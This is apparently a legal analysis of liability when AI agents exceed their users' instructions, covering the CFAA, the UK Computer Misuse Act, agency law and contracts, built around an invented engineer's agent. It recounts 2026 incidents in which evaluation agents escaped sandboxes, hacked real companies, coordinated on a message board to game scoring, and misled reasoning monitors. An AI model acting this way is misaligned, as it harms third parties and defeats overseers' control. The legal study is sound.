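Deleting the supplier's archives would count as damage, which the statute defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data. But (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) apply only to someone who enters "without authorization". Unlike (a)(2) and (a)(4), they don't cover someone who "exceeds authorized access". If an account holder enters with authorization and then deletes too much, a prosecutor probably has to use (a)(5)(A) and prove that the person intended the damage.

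Recklessness is easier to prove than intent because it requires only that a person knew of a serious risk and took it without a good reason, not that they meant to do the thing. In 1986 Congress deliberately made the standard for entry in (a)(2) stricter by changing "knowingly" to "intentionally". The Senate committee explained that it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. That explanation, which the Second Circuit quoted in *United States v. Morris* (1991), makes it harder to prosecute a careless developer.

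### The argument from recklessness

OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by August 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. That month, *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), argued that a company whose model did this might have committed the (a)(5)(B) offence. It argued that a company may be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it deliberately disables a model's safeguards and leaves the model some route to outside networks.

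That argument establishes only half of the offence. The recklessness in (a)(5)(B) concerns the damage that follows an entry, and the entry must still be intentional. A company that foolishly risks its model getting out has been reckless about the entry, and none of the five offences punishes that alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could sue on theories of recklessness or foreseeability, but a civil claim under the CFAA requires a violation of the statute, with the same mental element. The statute also bars claims for the negligent design of software.

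Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. They rely on two earlier cases in which software did harm nobody had planned.

The first is *Morris*. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how poor network security was, and designed the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. It was supposed to check whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would make their computers falsely report one, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often it would check each computer. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. By the time he and a friend sent out instructions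 for stopping the worm, the network was too clogged to deliver them.

A jury convicted him under the 1986 version of the damage offence, and he received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The Second Circuit disagreed, giving weight to a change in the statute's wording. The 1984 statute had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, whereas the 1986 version put "intentionally" before the access only. Congress has since split the provision into the three damage offences in the table.

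Under *Morris*, it is no defence for a developer or user that they did not choose the victim's computer, direct each step or want any harm. But Morris planned the unauthorized entry. He built the worm to enter computers on which he had no account, partly by guessing passwords, and only the scale of the damage surprised him. Someone who starts an AI agent on another task has not planned any unauthorized entry.

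*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) is a weaker precedent. The plaintiff claimed that the carmaker had damaged a vehicle's system through a remote software update. The damage was unintended, but a federal trial court in Georgia held that the complaint adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires. At that stage, a judge asks only whether the allegations would be enough if they were true. The case may well matter to a developer that pushes a faulty update onto its customers' machines. It is much less relevant when an agent enters a stranger's server and no one meant it to, because a company that sends an update means it to reach the customer's device.

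### What people ordered, and what the models did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent tries to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without Auto-review or the classifiers that block such work in its products. It relied instead on isolated virtual computers, which could fetch software packages through an internal service but were not supposed to reach the internet.

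The agents got out through that service, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own tests four days later. The agents had been told to hack, but as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out, nobody had told them to leave the test or attack another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a warning about "dangerous actions that no human directed".

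Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program, not to steal the answers, as early commentary had assumed. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent called its plan "arguably unauthorized". If a human employee had written that, it would be excellent evidence of intent.

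OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. A security alert on June 27 led responders to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5 responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the holes it knew of and resumed the tests on July 7. The leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

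The people at Anthropic knew less. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, after a review of 141,006 test runs. Claude models had been doing exercises in which they break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access but set no limits on where they could look. A misconfiguration had left them connected, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, knew.

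Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

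In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise, and that this was arguably reasonable. By September 9, it had changed its mind. It concluded that the models tended to disregard or misread strong evidence to the contrary, and that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the task. METR has agreed to investigate these incidents too.

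Anthropic called the behaviour "reckless", meaning that the models were willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. This finding about software doesn't establish that anybody at Anthropic was reckless in the legal sense.

Another incident fits the law firm's theory somewhat better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. They therefore chose to connect it to the internet, but that is different from choosing to enter someone else's computer.

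### Whether anyone committed a crime

Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* makes a case for each side. In favour of liability, it cites the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that intent in law depends on how something functions, not on what it is like inside. The models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems. If that purpose counts as intent, it supplies the intentional access that the recklessness argument lacks.

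The CFAA punishes persons, and the Ninth Circuit held in August that an AI assistant is a tool. The statute defines "person" to include any "legal or other entity", but that is a weak basis for treating a program as a criminal. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court to attribute the model's purpose to the company, which no court has done under this statute.

The company's own orders seem a more promising starting point. OpenAI did tell its agents to break into computers, and *Morris* shows that a defendant need not have a particular victim in mind. OpenAI would reply that it told them to break into computers it had set up for the purpose, and that the isolation, however imperfect, is evidence that it wanted the agents to stay there. Above the Law compares the tests to crash tests in which engineers disable the brakes to learn something. It notes that developers routinely remove safeguards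 to measure hacking ability, and concludes that OpenAI and its staff have a very good defence, though it finds "It's OK if a robot does it" an unsatisfying answer.

The warnings strengthen the case that OpenAI was reckless, particularly in restarting the tests two days after discovering a serious compromise. They don't establish intent. Criminal law sometimes treats people as intending a result that they know is practically certain to follow, but OpenAI had just repaired the faults it knew about, so its staff could honestly have expected the repairs to hold. The incidents they had seen also mostly involved agents misusing OpenAI's own systems. A company that repeats the experiment with similar precautions will have a weaker defence. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the British law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the next organization to struggle to say that it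 could not have foreseen the consequences.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA, the identity fraud and wire fraud statutes, and other federal criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. This specifically includes people who employ AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a later criminal or unlawful purpose. The order may make prosecutors more likely to bring a case, but it doesn't change the state of mind that any of these laws requires, because a president can't create a federal crime by executive order. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they write that companies may now face exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago".

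By late July both Hugging Face and OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement. No criminal charges over these incidents appear to have become public since, although prosecutors often investigate for a long time without announcing it. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is a civil case.

### The British offences

Mishcon de Reya doubts that OpenAI had the intent that section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires. It also sees a possible gap in the law where someone recklessly or negligently releases a system that can do real harm.

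Section 3 partly fills the gap by covering unauthorized acts by a person who intends to impair a computer, a program or data, or is reckless about doing so. "Doing an act" includes causing someone or something else to do it, and the intention or recklessness need not relate to any particular computer. A person who sets software running therefore can't escape liability merely because the software chose the target. The maximum sentence is ten years.

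But section 3, like section 1, requires that the person know at the time that the act is unauthorized. Much as under (a)(5)(B), recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the lack of permission. An English prosecutor would have some advantage, since they would need to prove only an unauthorized act, not access. They would still have to find a human being who knew that the act was unauthorized, and an American prosecutor faces the same difficulty with intent.

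### What a classifier's verdict proves about a person

Suppose the engineer had been awake and had watched the AI agent ask to log in to the supplier's server and the classifier approve it. Could the engineer say, "I thought that meant we were allowed"?

An honest belief that the agent's action was authorized would probably be a defence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), which concerned doctors convicted of prescribing drugs in ways the law did not authorize, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a doctor knew or intended that the prescriptions were unauthorized. A doctor's honest mistake was therefore a defence even if it was unreasonable, though a jury is less likely to believe that someone sincerely held an absurd view. *Ruan* concerned a drug statute, but its reasoning fits the CFAA well because under both laws the lack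 of authorization separates a crime from ordinary work.

The value of the approval would then depend on what the engineer understood about the product. Neither Claude Code's classifier nor the Codex reviewer is meant to establish whether the supplier has given permission, and an engineer who had read the documentation would have trouble claiming to have thought otherwise. A less experienced user might sincerely take the approval to mean that the action was allowed in every respect.

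An engineer who was asleep when the classifier approved the action can't argue that they relied on the approval, because they never saw it. They can argue more broadly that they left the classifier on because they expected the product to stop anything improper. This is decent evidence that they did not intend an unauthorized login, but lacking that intention would have been a defence even without the classifier.

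Refusals are likely to matter more in court than approvals because people see them more often. If the Codex reviewer had refused the login because the password belonged to somebody else, and the engineer had read that reason and told the agent to try again, the refusal would be strong evidence that the engineer knew the password was somebody else's.

#### Switching review off

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as though they knew it. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. The person must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court stressed that recklessness is not enough.

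Switching off a classifier rarely meets the test, because the person doing it is usually not trying to avoid finding out about a break-in they think is probably happening. OpenAI did it to measure its models' abilities, and a programmer who gives an agent full access usually wants fewer interruptions. Switching off a classifier can still help to prove recklessness. OpenAI later found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs it tested, and Anthropic found that its auto-mode classifiers would have blocked two of its three main incidents. A jury could reasonably question a developer who knows this and runs a similar test with neither review nor secure isolation.

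A user who keeps the classifier on while knowing that it makes mistakes knows about a general risk, which falls well short of believing that a particular login is probably illegal. A 17% miss rate, like that of Claude Code's launch version, means that the classifier approves 17% of the actions that overstep. Agents overstep in only a small share of their actions, so the chance that any given approved action is unauthorized is lower than 17%. By contrast, a manager who heard that the agent kept logging in to a supplier's server and told the staff to stop saving the logs would have a specific suspicion and would have acted to avoid confirming it.

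#### What a company knows

A company has no mind of its own, so courts look to the people who work for it. Since *New York Central Railroad v. United States* (1909), American courts have held companies criminally responsible for what an employee does within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English courts have traditionally looked for the required state of mind in someone senior enough to represent the company's "directing mind", though Parliament has been widening that rule.

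In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court went further and allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. Under this approach, OpenAI might "know" in July both what one team had noticed in May and what the responders found later, even if nobody had connected the two. Other courts have been wary of this, particularly where an offence requires intent, because combining several innocent people's partial knowledge doesn't create a purpose that none of them had. Even OpenAI's combined knowledge before July 8 would not have amounted to a decision to enter Hugging Face's computers.

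A classifier fits none of these rules, because it is not an employee. If it receives a page on which the supplier bans automated access and approves the login anyway, the company holds a record of the ban, but no person has learned of it. Treating everything a company's software processes as the company's knowledge would make a large company aware of almost everything, which would leave a knowledge requirement with little meaning. Courts in contract disputes over automated trading have likewise asked what the programmer knew. The record matters once an employee reads it, or once the company arranges for nobody to read it because it suspects what it would find.

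Even a clear log of such a system's conclusion may be poor evidence of the facts. Anthropic found that monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true.

### The engineer and the supplier's server

The engineer typed an instruction about the employer's own backup server. Nothing suggests they knew the settings file contained a password, let alone expected the agent to use it on somebody else's machine.

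If the password belonged to an account that the supplier had given the employer, the entry was probably authorized, in which case (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) don't apply. That leaves deliberate damage under (a)(5)(A). The engineer intended to delete files from the employer's server, which the employer had the right to permit, and didn't intend to destroy the supplier's originals.

If the password belonged to the supplier's technician, the entry was unauthorized and more of the offences could apply, but they all require a person who meant to enter. The agent used the password deliberately in some functional sense, but it isn't a person, and the engineer did not share its purpose. The British offences also fail because the engineer did not know of any unauthorized access or act.

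None of the employer's staff knew, so the employer is in no worse position than they are. The developer knew in general that its classifier sometimes approves actions it should block. At most, that knowledge might support a claim that the developer was careless or reckless in releasing the product, but recklessness about entry alone is not enough for any of these offences.

The result could be different if the engineer had written "use any login you can find". A jury might then infer that they intended the agent to enter computers without permission, and under *Morris* it wouldn't matter that they had not picked the supplier's server. The result could also be different if the engineer read the log and the supplier's complaint, changed nothing, and gave the agent the same task the following evening. The engineer would then have good reason to expect another login, and could hardly claim to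 be relying on the classifier to prevent it after seeing it approve the same login the night before.

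## How far the user's permission reaches under agency law

Before going home, the engineer in the invented case typed "free up space on the backup server". Agency law determines what such an instruction authorizes when someone else carries it out. Judges made most of this law, and American courts often rely on a summary of it called the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Its main rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Its Restatements aren't statutes, so a court can depart from them.

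### Why a program is not a legal agent

Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, an agency relationship begins when a principal "manifests assent" to another person acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person agrees. The principal must show assent by words or conduct, so a private wish isn't enough. The relationship is fiduciary, which means the agent must put the principal's interests first.

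Whether one party is liable for another's actions depends more on its right to control them than on whether it gave the other party money. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (2006) describes *Batzel v. Smith*, a 2003 case in which a website operator published an e-mail accusing a woman of owning paintings looted in the Second World War. A sponsor had given the operator $8,000. The judges agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's actions, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to decide what the site published.

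Only a person can be a principal or an agent. "Person" includes companies and governments but not software, which can't hold rights or owe duties. A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), therefore describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way nobody expected, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty machine. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for what an employee does on a "frolic", meaning private business during working hours, but DeMott sees no equivalent for a program.

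Kolt points out that the comment qualifies its view of programs with the words "at present" and cites only one article in support. The comparison with a fax machine is also outdated, since a fax machine doesn't choose where to send a document. But the comment's view depends on legal capacity, and a more capable model still owns nothing and can't be sued.

Unlike the AI agent, the engineer is a legal agent, because employees act for their employer and under its control. Agency law therefore applies directly between the employer and the engineer, but only by analogy between the engineer and the AI agent. The engineer's permission can't exceed the engineer's own authority, so an engineer who has no authority to spend the employer's money can't authorize a program to spend it.

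### The rules on authority

A legal agent has actual authority for an act if, at the time, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants it. In an example from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), a manager tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. Three delivery services can meet the deadline, for $75, $100 and $150, and the assistant picks the most expensive. The assistant probably had authority, because the manager stressed the urgency and set no budget. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an earlier version of the example in which the manager sets a limit of $100. An assistant who spends $150 in that case has exceeded the authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

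Actual authority also extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Desai and Riedl cite *Castillo v. Case Farms* (1999), in which a federal court in Texas held that a company's grant of authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange the workers' housing and transport.

Apparent authority protects third parties who reasonably believe that someone has authority and can trace that belief to the principal's own words or conduct. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls it ostensible authority, the usual term in England and Australia. DeMott recounts a 1917 case, *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, about a record company that hired singers to perform live beside its recordings. The company had told its agent to promise the singers payment only out of the revenue from each recital, but the agent promised to pay them regardless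 of revenue, as was usual in the music business. The agent's promise bound the company because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction.

In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a railway company sold old railcars to a man who wrote from a Recovery Express e-mail address, and his payment of $115,757.36 bounced. Recovery Express had given him the address but did not employ him. The court ruled against the railway, holding that an e-mail address alone doesn't give anyone reason to think its holder can buy railcars for the company. Otherwise, it reasoned, even a night watchman with a company address could sign the same contracts as the president.

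A subagent is a person whom a legal agent appoints to do part of the work, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If a homeowner lets the selling agent bring in a local colleague to show buyers round, the colleague is a subagent. Kolt explains that an agent normally needs some sign of the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, except in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. An AI agent that starts other AI agents has not appointed subagents, because none of them is a person. The approving classifier isn't a subagent either, because it isn't a person and the AI agent did not choose it.

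Courts also impute an agent's knowledge to the principal if that knowledge matters to the agent's work. A buyer whose agent discovers rot in a house can't later claim ignorance of it. If the engineer reads the session log in the morning, the employer will generally count as knowing what it contains, even if the engineer tells nobody. Until somebody reads the log, no person has knowledge of its contents that a court could impute to the employer.

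Ratification is a principal's approval of an act after it has happened. Suppose an assistant with no authority to buy anything orders a printer for the manager's business, and the manager, after hearing the details, says to keep it. The order then has the same effect as if the assistant had placed it with actual authority.

### Tool, analogy or legal status

Scholars disagree about how much of agency law should apply to software. On the simplest view, which follows the Restatement, an AI agent is a tool and everything it does is its user's act. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI programs are technologies people use and that people must answer for the results. They would judge those people by objective standards, such as reasonable care, so that a program's lack of intentions does not excuse them. They add that replacing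 a human agent with an AI agent should not reduce anyone's duty. Desai and Riedl object that Ayres and Balkin make software sound human by proposing to ascribe intentions to it, but both pairs hold people responsible.

Treating the AI agent as a tool gives an injured outsider someone to pursue, but it is less helpful for separating what the user permitted from what the user would have forbidden. If a faulty copier prints a thousand pages, the person who pressed the button has used the paper without choosing to. An employer needs to know what the engineer permitted when deciding whether to discipline them. A court applying Kerr's test for borrowed passwords also needs to know this when deciding whether a login served the job for which the supplier issued the account.

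A second group of scholars would therefore apply agency rules by analogy, under which an AI agent's act could fall outside its user's permission. Kolt uses agency law to study AI agents but doesn't claim that it governs them. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which site to use, what to sell or whom to sell it to. A human agent would have to interpret it reasonably and sometimes ask the principal for clarification. Kolt expects AI agents to need similar rules. *Delegation Rights* (2026) likewise treats an AI agent's authority as derived from the account holder's permission and no wider than it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that exceeds its user's permission by using its access to collect training data for the company behind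 the model.

Kolt also reports objections from two legal scholars. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that if bots had actual authority, the resulting relationship "would be unrecognizable as one of principal-agent". Simon Chesterman points out that a principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so a user might escape liability just when the software is hardest to control. A human agent can still be made to pay, like the assistant who owes $50, but an AI agent has no money, so the loss would stay with whoever dealt with it.

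This is a good reason to use the analogy to work out what the user permitted, but not a reason to let the user disown the act to an outsider. Desai and Riedl, similarly cautious, would use agency law "only by analogy", as a list of harms to avoid, and rely more on technical limits on what software can do.

The boldest proposal is to give AI agents a limited legal status of their own. Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), argue for the legal personhood of artificial agents, although Chopra, in *The Law of Artificial Agents*, describes the book's theory as one of legal agency "with or without legal personality". Under the milder version, a program could be a true legal agent, with authority to bind its principal up to a limit, but lack most of the rights a company has. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) defends such a status against the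 objection that AI isn't conscious. Corporations, trusts and states hold rights and make contracts without being conscious.

That is a fair answer about consciousness, but accountability is the harder problem. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but each has acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such human acting for it. Desai and Riedl fear that companies would use an AI agent's legal status as a shield. They cite Air Canada, which suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument in 2024. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports that critics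 of personhood also doubt that any current AI system meets the criteria.

Wu argues that the developer can hold or exceed delegated authority, but its code can't. The developer would be something like the engineer's legal agent, with a duty of loyalty and enough money to pay for exceeding its authority. But the Restatement's definition requires an agent to accept the principal's control, and a developer with a great many customers hardly agrees to work under the direction of each of them.

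### Acts the user never foresaw

A standing permission can authorize acts that the principal never thought of, and it would be of little use if it couldn't. The Restatement's comments to section 2.02 note that even an agent with detailed instructions must decide what to do when it is time to act. If a principal leaves a lot to the agent's discretion and later regrets it, the agent's reasonable choices still bind the principal. The test is whether a reasonable person in the agent's position would have inferred, from the instructions and the circumstances, that the principal wanted the act done.

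An act can be within the user's permission even when the agent's reason for it is mistaken. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a government department that lets an AI agent manage complaints and refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. If the agent pays a refund below that limit on a false premise, the payment is still within its actual authority. A standing permission with a spending limit is therefore likely to cover some bad decisions below the limit.

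In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the more discretion a principal delegates, the more of the risk the principal should bear. They had two AI agents negotiate a software licence in 100 simulated sessions, without contract templates or a negotiating playbook. The agents produced terms that appeared nowhere in their instructions and bluffed about their budgets and costs, and every session ended in agreement. A company that knows AI agents behave this way and still tells one to "negotiate the best available terms" can't plausibly claim that a term was unauthorized just because it is unusual.

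Much of this argument depends on fairness to a counterparty who relied on the agent's power to make a deal. It fits the storage company in the invented case better than the supplier, which made no deal and relied on nobody. The supplier may still have a claim, but protecting the supplier doesn't require pretending that the engineer permitted the deletion.

A standing permission can also lapse. Under section 3.09, actual authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Riedl and Desai discuss an AI agent that buys groceries, including eggs, just after an outbreak of bird flu. "Get the best price" was a clear enough instruction the week before, but now the user might prefer to go without eggs. One reporter's AI agent paid $31.43 for a dozen, including fees. A person sent to the shop would probably phone home,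 and an AI agent can easily send a message, so a guess is harder to defend, especially when the act is expensive or irreversible.

The test depends on an agent's reasonable belief, and a program may have no beliefs. Under Ayres and Balkin's objective standard, a court can instead ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from everything the AI agent had received, including the files and web pages it had opened.

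### What a machine approval adds

A machine's approval might widen the user's permission, interpret it, or just fail to stop the act. Widening is the least likely, because authority comes from the principal's words or conduct, and a program's verdict is neither. But a principal can choose to make someone else's verdict decisive. A manager may tell an assistant to buy whatever the accounts department approves, and section 8.09 requires an agent to follow lawful instructions from people the principal has designated. If the engineer had written "do anything the classifier allows", that would have been a reckless but valid standing permission, limited by the classifier's verdicts.

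The engineer didn't write that, and the products don't present approvals that way. Anthropic's rules test whether the user's message covers an action, which presupposes that the permission comes from the user. OpenAI states explicitly that turning on Auto-review does not grant any permission.

When a classifier finds that the user's message covers an action, it is interpreting the user's permission. A court could treat this interpretation like the opinion of a colleague who told a manager's assistant, "I'm sure she won't mind." The colleague may well be right, but can't consent for the manager. The weight of the classifier's opinion should also depend on how much information it had. Claude Code's classifier may have less than the reasonable person in the legal test would, so the better-informed Codex reviewer's interpretation deserves somewhat more weight.

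Classifiers approve many actions without determining whether the user consented. Anthropic's published list of actions to block has no entry specifically for purchases, and Codex can let a low-risk action through because the policy doesn't forbid it. A guard who admits a visitor because they aren't on a list of banned people hasn't invited them. Unless the record shows why the classifier approved an action, it is safest to assume that the classifier merely didn't block it.

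A refusal can be better evidence of what an AI agent is permitted to do than an approval. If an employer's administrator wrote the rule behind a refusal, the refusal applies the employer's own instruction, and an AI agent that reaches the same result another way has gone against that instruction. A refusal under the developer's rules would still give a reasonable agent cause to stop and check, even though it isn't an instruction from the employer.

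### Leaving a default in place

The engineer never chose machine approval, because it was the product's default. People can manifest assent by conduct, and sometimes by silence if anyone who objected would have spoken up. If an engineer read a first-time notice like Claude Code's, typed a task and went home, that is decent evidence of assent, because the engineer would have known that nobody would be there to answer questions. An engineer who never saw a notice and didn't know the setting existed expressed no assent by leaving it unchanged. There is less doubt about assent with Codex, because someone has to select Auto-review.

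Even an engineer who knew about the setting agreed only to how the session would run. The e-mail address in *CSX* showed that the company had some connection with the buyer, but not what he could buy. Similarly, leaving machine approval on shows only that the engineer was willing to let the session continue without being asked about every step. To find out which steps the engineer wanted, a court would have to look at the instruction, the employer's rules and past practice.

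The employer's administrator may have supplied part of the permission. If the administrator's job includes managing the product's settings, the rules they set are the employer's own manifestations, within the limits of the administrator's authority. An administrator who lists the storage company as a trusted destination permits some transfers of data to it. This doesn't authorize the engineer to sign a contract with that company, and an administrator who controls software settings may have no authority over customer records.

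The developer wrote the default rules, but it wasn't acting as the employer's legal agent, because the employer has no right to control what the developer puts in them. The employer can still adopt the defaults by reading them and rolling out the product. Adoption is a fair inference for something routine, such as installing software packages that a project already lists, but a poor one for a rule that the developer changed in last week's release without anyone at the employer noticing.

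The developer may also have interests of its own. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and pays the higher price because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. If a similar deal influenced the choice of storage company, the order's approval under the default rules would be very weak evidence of what the employer wanted. Under section 8.06, a principal can consent in advance to a human agent's conflict of interest, but only if the agent first discloses the material facts and the consent concerns a particular transaction or a specified type of transaction that could be expected in the ordinary course. A default that the employer never changed would fall far short of that standard.

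### The deleted archives and the storage order

The instruction named the backup server, but the AI agent deleted files on another company's machine. A reasonable assistant would not infer from a request to tidy the employer's storeroom that the employer wanted a supplier's stock destroyed, especially when the supplier couldn't get it back. The best argument that the engineer permitted the deletion is that it was "necessary" to the task, because the backup server mirrors part of the supplier's server and the next synchronization might have restored files deleted only locally. But the agent could have excluded the old archives from the mirror or left a note for the morning.

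Whether the engineer's permission covered the login is less clear. If the engineer's job included using the employer's account with the supplier, logging in to see what was filling the mirror could be incidental to the task. It would not be if the password belonged to the supplier's technician, because the engineer had no permission to pass on. In either case, the deletion went beyond the engineer's instruction. Treating the AI agent as a tool may still make the deletion the engineer's act, or the employer's, but it doesn't mean either of them permitted it. The classifier's approval doesn't change this, because misreading "free up space" can't expand what the engineer meant to allow.

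The permission more plausibly covers the $4,800 order. Moving files to new storage is a sensible way to free up space, and a purchase is often incidental to a larger task, as the housing was in *Castillo*. Much depends on the engineer's own authority. If the engineer regularly buys storage and may spend up to $5,000 without asking, the order is probably covered. If the employer requires a manager's signature above $1,000, the engineer couldn't have placed the order personally and couldn't permit a program to place it either.

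Even if the engineer had the power to spend that much, the size and length of the commitment count against finding that the order was authorized. The assistant with the urgent document had to act that afternoon, but the engineer was content to leave a full server until morning. The AI agent could have bought a month of storage, if the storage company sold it, or prepared the order and waited. Without a history of similar purchases, a reasonable agent probably wouldn't have thought the engineer wanted a year's contract. The employer may still have to pay, either because the storage company reasonably relied on the engineer's apparent authority or because the electronic-agent statutes attribute the order to the employer.

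### Keeping the benefit the next morning

If the order was unauthorized, the employer may still ratify it, and so become bound, by keeping the storage. Section 4.01 requires that the ratified act was "done by another", which is hard to apply to software. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018), which the American Law Institute summarizes, a marketing firm sent an unauthorized text message advertisement, and the plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified it. The Ninth Circuit held that a company can't ratify the act of someone who was not its agent and did not claim to be.

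Taken literally, this means the engineer can't ratify what the AI agent did, because a program isn't a legal agent and its order is already the engineer's own act. But the engineer is the employer's agent, so the employer can ratify the order as something the engineer did with a tool. A court doesn't have to decide the AI agent's legal status to reach that result.

Silence and continued use can amount to ratification if they reasonably suggest approval, but the employer must know the material facts. A manager who keeps using the storage after hearing only that "we have some extra storage now" has probably not approved a year's contract for $4,800, but one who has seen the invoice and tells staff to move more files there probably has. The employer must also accept or reject the order as a whole, so it can't keep a few cheap months and refuse the rest. Whoever ratifies the order must have the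 power to make such a purchase, because otherwise the engineer could bypass the employer's spending limits by ratifying it alone.

The deletion is different because the employer can't give back the freed space on the backup server, so merely having that space doesn't show approval. A manager who learned all the facts and decided to withhold surviving copies from the supplier because the employer liked the extra space would come much closer to ratifying the deletion. That decision could make the employer responsible for the deletion, but it wouldn't mean the supplier had given permission.

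The storage also holds the customer records that the AI agent copied during the night, so the employer may not be able to abandon it at once. If the employer tells the storage company that morning that it disputes the order, and uses the account only to retrieve and delete the records, a court is unlikely to find ratification. If the employer's nightly backups are still running there a month later, it will have trouble arguing that it never wanted the contract.

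## Whether the user is bound by a contract the AI agent made

The storage company in the invented case never saw the engineer's instruction to "free up space on the backup server." Its website accepted an order for a year of storage at $4,800, and it opened an account. The company wants to know whether it has a contract and with whom, and what the instruction meant matters little to it.

Contract law generally judges a party's words and conduct by what they would mean to a reasonable person on the other side, not by what the party privately intended. This helps the storage company, because a correctly completed order form looks the same whether a person or a program filled it in. But a contract still requires two parties to agree, and the only person on the buyer's side was asleep at the time.

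### What the American statutes settle

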